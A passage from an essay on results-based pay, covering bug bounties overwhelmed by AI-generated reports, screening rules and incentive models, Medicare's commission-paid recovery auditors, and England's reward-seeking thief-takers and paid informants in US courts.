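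The reporting rule gives some reason to expect more speculative reports. If a report costs $20 to file and carries no penalty, raising the prize from $31,337 to $101,010 lowers the chance of success that makes filing worthwhile from about 0.06% to 0.02%. However, the study's monthly count of newcomers, which includes people whose first report Google rejected, stayed roughly level for the rest of 2024. So the higher prizes did not attract a large number of new speculators within six months, though people already in the programme may have filed more freely.

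### The freeze on open-source reports

The open-source programme, one of the two that Wang and colleagues used for comparison, later ran into this problem. In March 2026 Google reported a "massive surge in AI-generated reports" there (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some contained hallucinated accounts of how an attacker could trigger a flaw. Others identified real coding mistakes, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, in parts of a program that never run. Presenting such a mistake as a security hole is inflation, and a reviewer may need longer to dismiss it than an invented flaw because the mistake is real.

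Google responded by demanding stronger proof for some reports and ending rewards for some less important ones. The rule quoted in CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) required "higher-quality proof", such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-testing service. Bug hunters could still use AI if they supplied this proof, although the article described the change as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions.

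The new rule did not control the volume of reports for long, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source software. In a statement quoted in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026), Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It will still process reports received before then and accept reports of supply-chain flaws, which let an attacker tamper with software before it reaches users. Google plans to redesign the programme and give an update in the first quarter of 2027. In the meantime, it has pointed bug hunters to its other bounties and to a scheme that pays for security improvements to open-source code.

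A larger bounty is unlikely to have caused this surge, since Google had recently been cutting rewards in the programme. Instead, c, the cost of producing a report, had fallen. The programme's price list also suggests that larger rewards were not the cause. A 2025 version offered up to $7,500 for a product vulnerability in Google's most important projects and up to $31,337 for a supply-chain flaw, yet Google had to close the lower-paying category. Invalid reports may have been concentrated where they were easiest to write. Google might also have received many bad supply-chain reports and tolerated them because a valid one is worth so much.

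SecurityWeek reported that the Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's awards, also paused new submissions. Google can do without outside bug hunters for a while more easily than most. Keverenge notes that PageBreak, one of Google's own AI agents, has found more than 500 flaws of a single type in the company's web applications. Nobody knows how many of the bugs that hunters report would have turned up anyway in an internal search like this, and Wang and colleagues list that as a major open question.

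### Screening rules

A principal can try to screen out bad reports without closing a programme. Each screening rule changes one or more terms of the reporting rule: the bounty B, the penalty F, the filing cost c or the chance of acceptance p.

| Rule | Who uses it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | GitHub; Google, for some reports | Raises c, and lowers p for false claims |
| Deposit | Cantina | Raises F |
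| Cap on submissions | Immunefi, Code4rena, Apple | Adds the value of a used slot to c |
| Reputation threshold | Sherlock, Node.js | Raises F, and removes B for people below the threshold |
| Ban | Bugcrowd | Raises F |
| Smaller or no reward | Google | Lowers B |

These rules, except Apple's and Google's, come from a survey in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026). Bugcrowd and HackerOne run bounties for software vendors. Immunefi, Cantina, Code4rena and Sherlock run them mainly for cryptocurrency projects.

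A proof of concept is a working demonstration of the flaw. GitHub began requiring one in May 2026, and Google has moved the same way in its Chrome and Android programmes. Security Affairs quotes Google as preferring short reports that contain little beyond a means of reproducing the bug. The requirement adds relatively little work for honest hunters if they needed a demonstration to convince themselves, whereas someone with an imaginary bug has to forge one. It works badly when the only convincing demonstration would be an attack. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, reported exposed private keys and got no bounty because the reviewers wanted proof of exploitation, which would have meant breaking in.

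Cantina asks for a deposit with each report. It keeps the money if it considers the report spam or low-effort AI output, and returns it if a rejected report was made in good faith. Suppose the bounty is $1,000, the deposit $100 and the filing cost $1. Someone sure to lose the deposit on rejection needs about a 9% chance of acceptance to make filing worthwhile. Someone who expects to get it back nine times out of ten loses an average of $10 per rejection and needs only about a 1% chance. So the deposit deters careless reporters much more than careful ones, as long as Cantina can tell them apart.

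A cap makes each report use up a scarce slot. If the best alternative use of the slot is worth s on average, filing pays only when

p ≥ (F + c + s) / (B + F).

If a cap forces a hunter to choose between a doubtful report and another worth $50, with a $1,000 bounty and a $1 filing cost, the doubtful report needs at least a 5.1% chance of earning the bounty to be worth filing, up from 0.1% without the cap. Someone with nothing better to submit loses nothing by using the slot, though the cap still limits how much work that person can cause. Immunefi allows new accounts one report every 24 hours until a report earns a payment. Code4rena sets stricter limits for people with poor records.

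Apple limits how many reports a researcher may have open at once. It introduced the cap in June 2026 after unvalidated AI findings had swollen its queue, according to Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*. Apple has not disclosed the limit, and researchers who reach it reportedly have to wait 30 days before filing again, unless Apple grants them extra capacity. Under a cap on open reports, how much a researcher gives up by filing one depends partly on how quickly the principal closes it. If Apple takes months to close a report, a careful researcher who has found several real flaws has to hold some back.

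Under reputation thresholds, every rejected report can reduce a researcher's future income. Since July 2023 Sherlock has withheld payouts from researchers who fall short of a minimum number and share of valid reports. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, goes further and blocks anyone without a record on HackerOne. That stops throwaway accounts, but it also turns away first-time reporters who have found a serious flaw. Like any confirmation rate, the record also counts against people who choose to examine well-tested software.

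Bugcrowd announced permanent bans in March 2026 for people who mass-submit weak reports in the hope that a few will pay. Its queue of reports had grown by 334% in three weeks. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* adds that some companies suspended their bounty schemes. However, curl found that a ban does little to stop someone who can open a new account.

### Why hunters skip the checking

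False reports were common long before AI could write them. In Bugcrowd's public programmes, 34.5% of submissions between January 2013 and June 2015 were invalid. On HackerOne, 54% were invalid before the platform began to act against them. HackerOne then let programmes set a minimum accuracy for hunters and limit how often they could report, and said the invalid share had fallen to around 25%. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) presents a model for comparing such policies.

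A hunter in the model divides time between searching and checking. Searching for a time t turns up D(t) possible vulnerabilities, and a fraction Φ of them are real. Checking for a time v settles I(v) of the finds, and the hunter discards those that prove false. Both activities have diminishing returns. The hunter then reports everything that passed the check along with everything unchecked, so the number of invalid reports is

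(1 − Φ) × (D(t) − I(v)).

The organisation pays a bounty b for each valid report. If the hunter's time is worth W per hour, the hunter earns

bΦD(t) − W(t + v).

In this formula, time spent checking only reduces the hunter's payoff. Checking cannot make a find real, and a false report carries no penalty for the hunter, who therefore does best not to check at all. This leads to honest overflagging, even though the organisation, which pays to process every report, would gladly have paid for some of that checking.

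Laszka and colleagues consider three remedies. One is an accuracy threshold: the organisation accepts reports only from hunters whose share of valid reports is at least α. Hunters respond by doing the minimum, which means checking a fraction

(α − Φ) / (α(1 − Φ))

of their finds. If one find in five is real and the threshold is 74%, they have to check about 91% of them. Another remedy limits the number of reports per hunter. The third, which Laszka and colleagues propose themselves, subtracts a sum from the hunter's pay for each invalid report. They call it a validation reward, but in the reporting rule it is simply F. With one find in five real, a deduction of more than a quarter of the bounty makes it a losing bet to file an unchecked find.

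They then compared the remedies in a numerical example where a valid report is worth 10 to the organisation and any report costs 1 to process. The table shows how much each remedy, at its best setting, could raise the organisation's net benefit.

| Remedy | Hunters all good at checking | Half the hunter types poor at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on reports | 55% | 13% |
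| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The limit on reports was also the easiest remedy to get wrong. A limit that was too tight discouraged so much searching that the organisation did worse than with no policy. The deduction performed best by a wide margin when hunters differed, because each could choose how much to check instead of having to meet a shared accuracy threshold. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later used a similar idea in its AI Cyber Challenge, multiplying scores by accuracy. If the bounty was too low, though, none of the remedies helped, and even the deduction could drive hunters away.

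The model behind these results covers careless hunters, but not those who invent flaws or return under a new name to escape a bad record. Laszka and colleagues also mention an old proposal to charge testers for processing their reports, which they say nobody had adopted because it would deter too many people. Cantina's deposits, ten years later, are close to this proposal.

### When screening drives away the wrong people

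Oyama and colleagues study the harm that screening can do. They start from a 2024 model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang in which honest experts and criminal attackers race to find the same severe bugs. The vendor pays a bounty if an expert finds a bug first, but suffers a costly breach if an attacker does.

Screening adds a cost to taking part, such as the time it takes to build a demonstration or the money tied up in a deposit. Experts join as long as their expected earnings cover that cost. When it goes up, some leave, and those who remain face less competition, so the process stops once earnings have risen enough to match. Attackers never submit anything, so they pay none of this cost and begin to win more of the races. The vendor also has fewer reports to read. Its total cost has three parts:

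damage from attackers + bounties paid + β × total search effort by experts.

The last part is the vendor's triage cost, where β measures how much processing work each unit of search effort creates. In the main example, stricter screening cuts the number of experts from about 26 to about 9 while the posted bounty stays the same.

| Triage burden β | Vendor's cost, light screening | Vendor's cost, strict screening | Change |
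|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.100 | 14.277 | +1.177 |
| 0.20 | 14.950 | 15.013 | +0.062 |
| 0.40 | 16.801 | 15.748 | −1.053 |

Strict screening hurts the vendor when the triage burden, β, is below about 0.211 and helps when it is above. That threshold is in the model's own units and can't be converted into dollars per report, so the direction of the other results is more useful. If a breach costs the vendor 100 instead of 30, the threshold rises to 0.849, so strict screening helps vendors with the most to lose only when their triage burden is much heavier. In the main example, a vendor that can freely readjust its bounty never gains from stricter screening, because it could reduce the number of experts at lower cost by paying them less.

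A platform could easily miss the harm, because average success per researcher improves even as the group finds fewer bugs. In the example, each remaining expert's chance of winning a race rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Wang and colleagues' results make it more plausible that real programmes could lose their best people this way, because the most productive hunters appeared to respond to pay and a costly screening rule amounts to a pay cut.

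However, the model leaves out the main reason for screening, which is to remove junk reports. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that it contains none, because all its reports come from experts looking for severe bugs. Laszka and colleagues include many invalid reports but no attackers. A programme where most submissions are worthless, as Google's was by October 2026, stands to save far more on triage than in Oyama and colleagues' example.

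The race between attackers and honest researchers may also be overstated. In the main example, attackers win most of the time. With more realistic shares, the threshold falls to between 0.03 and 0.20, which makes screening look better. Attackers and honest researchers also may not be looking for the same bugs. Oyama and colleagues cite estimates by RAND, a research organisation, that two parties have a less than 1% chance of finding the same flaw over 90 days and about a 40% chance over 14 years. If the overlap is small, losing an expert helps an attacker only slightly.

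Vendors can use mostly their own records to test cautiously whether a new rule has helped. In the worst case, attackers find every severe bug that the departed experts would have reported. The rule has therefore certainly helped if it saved more on triage and bounties than the cost of a breach multiplied by the fall in valid severe reports. For example, a vendor that expects a breach to cost $1 million, and receives two fewer valid severe reports after tightening its rules, can be sure only if it saved more than $2 million. If it saved less, it cannot tell whether the rule helped, because it cannot see how many of the unreported bugs attackers went on to find.

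## Medicare auditors paid a share of the errors they find

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for elderly and disabled people, mostly pays claims first and checks them later. Its claims processors handle more than a billion claims a year, and by law they must pay within 30 days any claim that appears to be in order. *Medicare payment operations and their role in identifying improper payments* (2026), a report from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, puts improper payments in the traditional programme at $28.8 billion for fiscal year 2025, or 6.6% of its total payments. Most of that was due to missing paperwork. To recover some of the money, Medicare hires private firms, known as Recovery Audit Contractors, which re-examine paid claims and receive a percentage of the amounts they correct.

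Congress required Medicare to pay these auditors a commission. Medicare's other contractors had always worked for a fixed annual budget, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) explained, and critics were already warning that a commission would encourage auditors to deny claims aggressively. A trial from 2005 to 2008 corrected $1.03 billion in payment errors, of which only $37.8 million was underpayments to hospitals and doctors. The national programme followed in 2009, with one firm in each of four regions. Auditors earn a fee on underpayments as well as overpayments. According to Medtrade's *They're Here*, fees ranged from 9% to 12.5% for most claims and from 14% to 17.5% for medical equipment.

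### What the auditors looked for

An audit usually starts with software that searches claims for likely errors. The firm then asks for the patient's records, and a nurse or medical coder reads them. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) analyzed records of 4.5 million audits of hospital stays. In 2011, 57% of the manual reviews ended with no finding, 37% found an overpayment and 6% found an underpayment.

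Some errors leave hard evidence. For example, auditors found almost $3 million in bills for services to dead patients, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Recovery Audit Contractors and Improper Payments*. But in 2011 Medicare also let auditors challenge whether a patient had needed to be admitted to hospital, which is a matter of medical judgement.

Auditors had good reason to look at admissions, because hospitals gained by admitting borderline patients. Nudelman (2014), in *Current Hospital Issues in the Medicare Program*, testified for the Inspector General that Medicare paid an average of $5,142 for a short inpatient stay and $1,741 when a hospital kept the patient under observation as an outpatient. Chest pain was the most common reason for both. An auditor on a 10% commission gained about $514 by deciding afterwards that a short-stay admission was unnecessary. Auditors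 reclaimed $229 million from hospitals in 2010 and $3.15 billion in 2012.

The commission may also have led auditors to neglect fraud referrals. Their contracts required them to refer suspected fraud, but their fee depended on the payments they corrected. In fiscal years 2010 and 2011, they reviewed 2.6 million claims, found errors in half and made six fraud referrals. Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that auditors will neglect work they aren't paid for. Medicare also gave them little reason to refer fraud, since it had not acted on any of the six referrals by November 2012.

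### How often hospitals appealed and won

A hospital that disputes a denial has five levels of appeal. The claims processor reviews the case again, followed by an independent contractor. The third level is a hearing before an administrative law judge, who decides the case afresh. The fourth is a departmental appeals board, and the fifth is a federal court.

Hospitals report much higher rates of appeal and success than the official figures show. Nudelman reported that providers had appealed about 6% of overpayment findings and won almost half of those appeals. The Medicare agency, CMS, reported similar numbers for fiscal 2011, according to HME News' *CMS publishes RAC results* (2013). In hospital surveys cited in California Healthline's *OIG*, hospitals appealed 40% or more of denials and won 70% of those appeals. A Connecticut hospital executive went further in a briefing to congressional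 staff, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health leaders to Congress*.

| Source | Share of denials appealed | Share of appeals won | Share of all denials overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudelman | 6% | Almost half | About 3% |
| CMS, fiscal 2011 | 6.7% | 43.6% | 2.9% |
| Hospital surveys | At least 40% | 70% | At least 28% |
| Connecticut executive | 96% | 94% | 90% |

The share of appeals that providers win is a poor measure of how often auditors are wrong, because providers choose which denials to appeal. Suppose auditors deny 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. Providers appeal 29 of the wrong denials and 38 of the 900 correct ones, and the appeals bodies decide every case correctly. Providers then appeal 6.7% of denials and win 43% of their appeals, close to what CMS reported, although only 10% of the denials were wrong. Both percentages would be the same if 300 denials had been wrong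 and providers had still appealed 29 of those and 38 of the correct ones.

So the low appeal rate does not show that the auditors were right either. In fiscal 2011 about a third of all overpayment findings concerned home medical equipment, and those averaged roughly $115 each. Few suppliers would go through several rounds of appeal for $115, however wrong the denial. A hospital that stands to lose $5,000 has much more reason to appeal, which probably explains some of the gap between the official figures and the surveys. If providers tend to appeal their stronger cases, and the appeals bodies are usually right, the auditors' true error rate in 2011 was between 3% and 44%.

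Critics often cited a higher figure. Members of Congress wrote that auditors had an incentive to deny correct claims, and pointed to hospitals' 72% success rate on appeal (*Health Data Management's Congress to Sebelius*). But that figure covers all hospital appeals that judges decided in fiscal 2010 under Part A, Medicare's hospital insurance, regardless of who made the original denial. It also predates most of the audits of unnecessary stays. Individual judges ruled fully for the appellant in anywhere from 18% to 85% of cases. Their staff told the Inspector General that some judges would grant an appeal that others would refuse on the same facts.

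Checking a random sample of the auditors' decisions avoids the selection problem. According to HealthExec's *RAC report to Congress disputes accusations of poor accuracy*, CMS hires an independent contractor to do this every month and told Congress that its data showed the auditors were accurate. However, a contractor that applies CMS's reading of the rules cannot determine whether that reading is too strict, which was much of what hospitals and judges disputed.

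### The appeals backlog

The number of appeals reaching judges doubled between fiscal 2012 and 2013, and the hearings office expected a backlog of a million claims by late 2014. Hospitals waited about two years. The delay also began to affect some patients' own appeals, even though patients had priority.

Auditors could create work for hospitals without paying for most of it. At its hearing *Program Integrity Oversight of Recovery Audit Contractors* (2013), the Senate Finance Committee heard that one Montana hospital had spent nearly $1 million in a year responding to audits and had hired three extra people. The hospital's chief financial information officer complained that auditors faced no penalty when they lost an appeal.

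Medicare tried to reduce disputes. From 2013, its "Two Midnights" rule stopped auditors from questioning the necessity of any stay that spanned two midnights. This replaced an argument about medical need with a count that anyone could check. In August 2014, Medicare offered to return part of the disputed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals. Shi assumes that the auditors kept their fees on those claims because Medicare had already paid the fees. Medicare also paused the programme, and when audits of hospital stays resumed in late 2015, auditors had much less freedom.

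### What the safeguards do to the auditor's incentive

An auditor must return its fee if the provider wins at any level of appeal. For a fee B, if providers appeal a doubtful denial with probability a and win with probability w, the auditor keeps on average

B × (1 − aw).

An auditor who denies a claim for a $514 fee, and must return the fee if an appeal succeeds, can expect to keep $370 on average, given a 40% chance of appeal and a 70% chance that the appeal succeeds. Clearing the claim earns nothing. Returning the fee therefore makes a doubtful denial less profitable but does not turn it into a loss, as forfeiting a deposit would.

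Defending a denial can cost the auditor money, however. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025), which sets the terms for three of the five current regions, requires the auditor to join as a full party in at least half of the cases that reach a judge, and to take a lesser part in half of the rest. If that costs more than the fee, the auditor has a reason to drop weak cases that a hospital is likely to take to a judge.

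Auditors also wait longer for their fees. *CMS gives the RA program a makeover with more changes in store (2016)* describes contract changes that withhold the fee until the second level of appeal is over. Previously, auditors could collect the fee and hold it while the appeal continued. The delay gives them a reason to prefer denials that providers will accept over denials that providers will fight. Providers are more likely to accept sound findings, but also findings too small to be worth appealing. Auditors can still be paid before the judge's hearing, the stage of appeal where hospitals have done best.

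CMS expects auditors to be right at least 95% of the time in the monthly checks and adds 0.2 percentage points to the fee for each point above that. An auditor on a 15% fee would therefore earn 16% if its accuracy rose from 95% to 100%, but it would earn less overall if that meant giving up more than about 6% of its recoveries. CMS pays a larger bonus, 1.5 points, for reviewing claims less than six months old. The threat of losing work is probably a stronger incentive for accuracy, since CMS can withdraw audit topics, allow fewer record requests or end the contract if an auditor performs badly.

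A smaller bonus rewards auditors whose denials survive more than 90% of first-level appeals. This measure has the selection problem, because an auditor scores worse if the providers it audits appeal only their best cases. CMS chose not to base the bonus on judges' decisions. In a declaration for CMS in a lawsuit brought by hospitals, Mills (2018) explained that judges only have to give the agency's guidance "substantial deference", so an auditor could follow the guidance and still lose.

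Limits on record requests work like the caps on bug reports, and steer auditors towards the claims most likely to contain errors. CMS sets lower limits for providers with low denial rates, so careful hospitals get fewer requests. But this could also give auditors a reason to deny more claims, because a higher denial rate lets them request more records from that hospital later. Unused requests expire after 45 days, so auditors have little reason to save them.

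CMS must also approve each audit topic in advance, including the rules the auditor will apply, which leaves the auditor less room for judgement. Auditors then have to give providers 30 days to discuss a finding before the claims processor acts on it, so an auditor can correct a mistake before the provider has to appeal.

### What the audits saved and what they cost

Shi's study, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024, measures how the audits affected hospitals' behaviour. Auditors focus on hospitals they suspect, so comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading. Shi instead compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between audit regions, before and after the 2011 expansion. For example, the auditor reviewed 1.44% of admissions at an Oklahoma hospital, while a different firm reviewed an average of 5.42% at its neighbours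 in Kansas. To exclude the effect of a hospital's own conduct on its audit rate, Shi predicted that rate from the rates at other hospitals in the same state.

Where auditors reviewed one more percentage point of admissions in 2011, hospitals admitted 1.9% fewer Medicare patients by 2012. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6%, and longer stays hardly changed. Admissions remained lower in 2014 and 2015, when there were far fewer audits. In the simple inspection game, violations would have returned once audits fell. Shi attributes the lasting drop to software that many hospitals had bought to check admissions against Medicare's rules, and had no reason to remove.

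For each extra percentage point in a hospital's audit rate, Medicare paid about $88,000 in fees by 2015 and saved $2.08 million, or $24 per dollar of fees. Deterred admissions made up 89% of the savings. These figures assume that Medicare returned 68% of the reclaimed money under the 2014 settlement. If Medicare had kept all of it, the savings would have been $29 per dollar of fees, with 72% coming from deterred admissions.

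Hospitals spent $178 to $218 on administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, mostly in one burst in 2011. Medicare still saved nearly $4 for every dollar that it and the hospitals spent on fees and administration. But much of that saving is revenue that hospitals lost. Society gains only to the extent that hospitals stopped providing care that was not worth its cost.

To see whether patients suffered, Shi used the Two Midnights rule and data from Florida emergency departments. A patient who arrives just after midnight is less likely to stay for two midnights than one who arrives just before, so admitting them is more likely to trigger an audit. After the rule took effect, the admission rate for patients arriving just after midnight fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to those arriving just before. The patients arriving after midnight were no more likely to return to a hospital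 within 30 days. Among patients of moderate severity, admissions fell by as much as a quarter, again without a detectable rise in return visits.

However, observation stays rose by the same 0.7 points. Hospitals kept these patients under observation rather than sending them home, so many may have received similar care at a lower price. Counting return visits also leaves out a financial harm to patients. Medicare covers a nursing home stay only after three inpatient nights, and nights under observation do not count. Nudelman described about 2,000 hospital stays after which patients without enough inpatient nights had to pay an average of $11,000 for nursing care themselves.

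### Did the auditors overreach?

Shi's results count against the claim that auditors denied stays more or less indiscriminately. Hospitals that already had the checking software in 2010 had fewer denials, so the auditors' decisions must have been at least somewhat related to Medicare's rules. The results on return visits also suggest that the admissions that hospitals gave up had little medical value.

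But Shi did not test whether individual denials were correct, and a hospital that fears wrongful denials will cut back too. Auditors could well have saved Medicare a great deal of money while denying many legitimate claims. The pay scheme encouraged them to decide close cases against the hospital, and CMS was slow to check whether they did. According to Nudelman, four of its eight evaluations of auditors in 2010 and 2011 contained nothing on how accurately or effectively they identified overpayments. The hospitals' strongest complaint is about the cost of disputes, which fell on them and on the appeals system.

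### The programme in 2026

The audits continue on a much smaller scale. Two companies, Performant and Cotiviti, cover the five regions. MedPAC credits the auditors with $227.8 million in savings for fiscal 2024, whereas they corrected $2.57 billion in payments in fiscal 2014. Their topics are now narrow and well defined, such as billing for drugs in multidose vials or for too many hip braces. Paying auditors a commission is safer on these topics because the records usually show whether a bill was correct. But the narrower audits may do less to deter unnecessary admissions, and deterring them produced most of the savings in Shi's study.

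Medicare began testing a related form of pay in 2026. In parts of six states, technology companies use AI to help decide whether selected treatments, such as steroid injections for back pain, meet Medicare's coverage rules. Providers can ask for approval beforehand or face a review before Medicare pays. The companies receive a percentage of the spending they prevent, adjusted for measures that include providers' experience of the process. A wrong refusal can delay or prevent treatment, whereas recovery auditors dispute payment for care the patient has already received. The trial excludes emergency care and services where a long delay would put patients at substantial risk.

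## Informants and thief-takers paid for convictions

In eighteenth-century England, the government paid people for convictions that could get the defendant hanged. There were no public prosecutors, and constables seldom went looking for criminals, so the victim of a robbery usually had to find the culprit and take the case to court. Many victims never did, because prosecuting took time and money, the robber's friends might take revenge, and some victims did not want to be responsible for a hanging.

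Parliament tried to overcome this reluctance with money. From 1692 it offered £40 to anyone who caught a highway robber and secured a conviction, and it later extended the reward to burglary, counterfeiting and other offences. For most of the period from 1720 to 1752, royal proclamations added £100 for street robberies in and around London. One conviction could therefore earn £140 at a time when an artisan's family spent about £40 a year, according to *Blood Money and the Bloody Code* (Clayton and Shoemaker, 2022).

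Judges divided each reward among the people who had helped, typically about seven. These might include the victim, passers-by, a constable and even an accomplice who had testified to escape prosecution. In one 1730 case, the constable who recovered the stolen goods received £50, the robber's accomplice £30, and the victim, who had been seriously wounded, £12.

### What the rewards changed

Clayton and Shoemaker examined records of 2,251 rewards and compared them with trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, and in south-west England. When the £100 reward was on offer, over two-thirds more people stood trial for highway robbery at the Old Bailey than when it had lapsed. But the government proclaimed the £100 reward because it thought robbery was rising, so there may have been more robbers to try. The share of Old Bailey trials for the main offences that had carried a reward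 also fell after the £40 rewards ended in 1818, from 10.5% in the ten years before to 6.8% in the ten years after.

Rewards may also have changed verdicts. Juries often spared a thief's life by convicting on a lesser charge, and those verdicts earned no reward. Between 1720 and 1751, Old Bailey juries convicted 52.8% of accused highway robbers on the full charge, compared with 32.6% of all defendants. But juries did not convict unusually often in reward cases if convictions on lesser charges are included. Clayton and Shoemaker infer that jurors remained sceptical but victims and witnesses who wanted the money pushed harder for the full charge.

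That would be inflation, but juries may also have thought robbers more dangerous than other thieves. In south-west England, where the extra £100 was never available, juries around 1750 convicted 52.3% of accused highway robbers on the full charge, almost the same share as in London. So the larger reward, at least, does not seem to have affected verdicts much.

People who worked in the courts had no doubt that money affected testimony. John Townshend, a police officer with over thirty years' experience at the Old Bailey, told a parliamentary committee in 1816 that officers often had the power to "turn the scale, when the beam is level". He said they would favour conviction because they profited from it.

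### The McDaniel gang

Thief-takers earned money by catching criminals and recovering stolen goods, and some staged crimes to collect the rewards. The most notorious was Stephen McDaniel. According to London Lives, an online history of the city, he had apparently worked for Henry Fielding, the magistrate who founded the Bow Street Runners, an early detective force. Fielding dismissed him in 1751.

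McDaniel's gang used both fabrication and provocation. McDaniel, John Berry and Mary Jones falsely accused Joshua Kidden of robbing Jones. The authorities hanged Kidden in February 1754, although even the prison chaplain was convinced he was innocent. In another case, the gang prosecuted Peter Kelly and John Ellis for a robbery it had arranged. *Hone's interesting history of the memorable blood conspiracy* accused the gang of "procuring two boys to commit a robbery". The pamphlet also alleged that the gang had sent seventy people to their deaths through false testimony and collected £1,720. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because £1,720 would cover only 43 rewards of £40.

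Joseph Cox, a high constable in Kent, exposed the gang in August 1754, when Kelly and Ellis came to court. The law had no obvious punishment for what the gang had done. According to Cox's published account, the court found the conspirators guilty on every point but left the sentence to senior judges because the case was so unusual. At another trial in June 1756, McDaniel, Berry and Jones were convicted of murdering Kidden and sentenced to death, but they went to the pillory instead. Judges may have doubted that perjury could count as murder, or officials may have feared what the gang would reveal about them.

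Historians disagree about how common such schemes were. Ruth Paley, who studied London's thief-takers from 1745 to 1754, thought corruption was endemic. She argued that the authorities tolerated it because moving against the thief-takers risked exposing the whole system. J. M. Beattie studied the City of London in the early 1730s and found only one possible case, which involved entrapment.

Clayton and Shoemaker also see little evidence of widespread corruption. They identified 485 people who shared in rewards between 1728 and 1733. Of these, 91.5% appeared in only one of the court sessions with surviving records, so few people can have made a living from rewards. By 1749 to 1751, however, thief-takers and Runners had a share in five of the eleven London rewards with surviving lists of recipients.

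Successful perjury is hard to find in court records, because a lie that convinced everyone looks like any other testimony. Also, most of Clayton and Shoemaker's evidence comes from the Old Bailey, but McDaniel's gang seems to have taken most of its cases elsewhere.

### How the rewards ended

The £100 rewards ended in June 1752, after Fielding persuaded the Privy Council, the king's advisers, to stop offering them. Critics complained that rewards encouraged perjury and made juries reluctant to convict. If they were right about juries, the rewards also hurt honest victims, because jurors could not easily tell them from paid liars.

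The £40 rewards survived the McDaniel scandal. In the early 1780s the government paid about 300 a year, more than twice as many as around 1750. Opinion turned against them partly because of the number of hangings. Between 1783 and 1787, London executed 231 people for highway robbery, burglary and housebreaking, and the term "blood money" came into wider use for the rewards. William Garrow, a defence lawyer, asked one thief-taker in court what the price of the defendants' blood would be if the jury convicted them. Parliament abolished the rewards in 1818, for the same reasons that critics had given in 1752.

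### Williamson and Cervantes-Pacheco

American courts later had to decide whether a jury should hear testimony from an informant whose pay depends on results. In 1960 Robert Moye left federal prison after serving three years for whiskey offences, and complained that no bootlegger had helped him or paid him what he was owed. He offered to work for federal liquor investigators, who promised him $10 a day, plus $200 for catching Jack Williamson and $100 for catching Williamson's half-brother, Morris Lowrey. Moye ordered whiskey from Williamson, and an undercover investigator watched Williamson and Lowrey deliver 179 gallons.

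In *Williamson v. United States* (1963), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, reversed both convictions. It would not approve a contingent fee for evidence against named people about crimes not yet committed, because an informant paid this way might frame innocent people or entrap them into breaking the law. But the court did not rule out such fees altogether. The government had offered no explanation for this one, but might have justified it by showing that it already knew the men were selling illegal liquor and that it had told Moye, the informant, not to induce a crime.

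Judge Brown agreed with the result, but found the bounty revolting whether or not it had induced a crime. He said that drug addicts who work as informants are also paid by results, because they know the police will drop them if they produce nothing. Judge Cameron, dissenting, used the same point to defend the fee. He argued that if nearly every informant works on these terms, banning such terms would deprive the government of one of its best means of fighting crime.

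After the ruling, the government retried Williamson without Moye's testimony, and in 1965 the Fifth Circuit upheld his conviction in a second *Williamson v. United States* decision.

The Fifth Circuit narrowed the rule in later decisions. In *Hill v. United States*, the agent could point to the suspect's record and complaints from neighbours. In *Bullock v. United States* (1967), the court upheld a conviction although the informant had been promised an unspecified bonus for success. It had never reversed another conviction under the rule by 1987, when it dropped the rule in *United States v. Cervantes-Pacheco*.

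The informant in that case was Frank Kelly, a pilot who had worked on more than 35 investigations. He joined a group smuggling marijuana from Colombia and gave investigators the $20,000 advance the smugglers paid him. The government would decide his fee at the end of the case, and his supervisor planned to recommend $20,000 because his performance had been "great". Kelly testified that the fee did not depend on anyone's arrest or conviction, a claim the dissenting judges did not believe.

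The majority's main argument was a comparison with plea bargains. Courts routinely let juries hear accomplices who are testifying in return for a shorter sentence, and a shorter sentence is a stronger motive to lie than a fee. The majority therefore saw no sense in excluding Kelly. It also noted that one of the defendants had admitted nearly everything Kelly said. The Fifth Circuit relied on four safeguards:

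- The government must not knowingly use false testimony or encourage it.
- It must tell the defence about the fee fully and in good time.
- The defence must be able to question the informant and the government's agents about the fee.
- The judge should warn the jury that a paid witness's credibility is suspect.

Judge Goldberg replied in dissent that if plea bargains also tempt witnesses to lie, they are a problem too. His reply is fair because the majority compared two motives for lying without evidence of how often either produces lies. The majority quoted with approval the view in *United States v. Grimes*, a 1971 ruling from another appeals court, that informants on contingent fees are no more likely to lie or manufacture crimes than witnesses with more common motives, but the opinion cited no data for this factual claim.

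The safeguards are also weaker than they look. A prosecutor who obeys the ban on knowingly using false testimony can still present an informant's lie without realising it. Disclosure depends on the prosecution's honesty. Prison Legal News reported in December 2024 that a federal appeals court had granted relief to a California prisoner because prosecutors failed to correct an informant who falsely denied receiving any benefit. Cross-examination can show jurors that a witness had a reason to lie, but they still have to guess whether the witness lied.

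### How often rewarded informants lie

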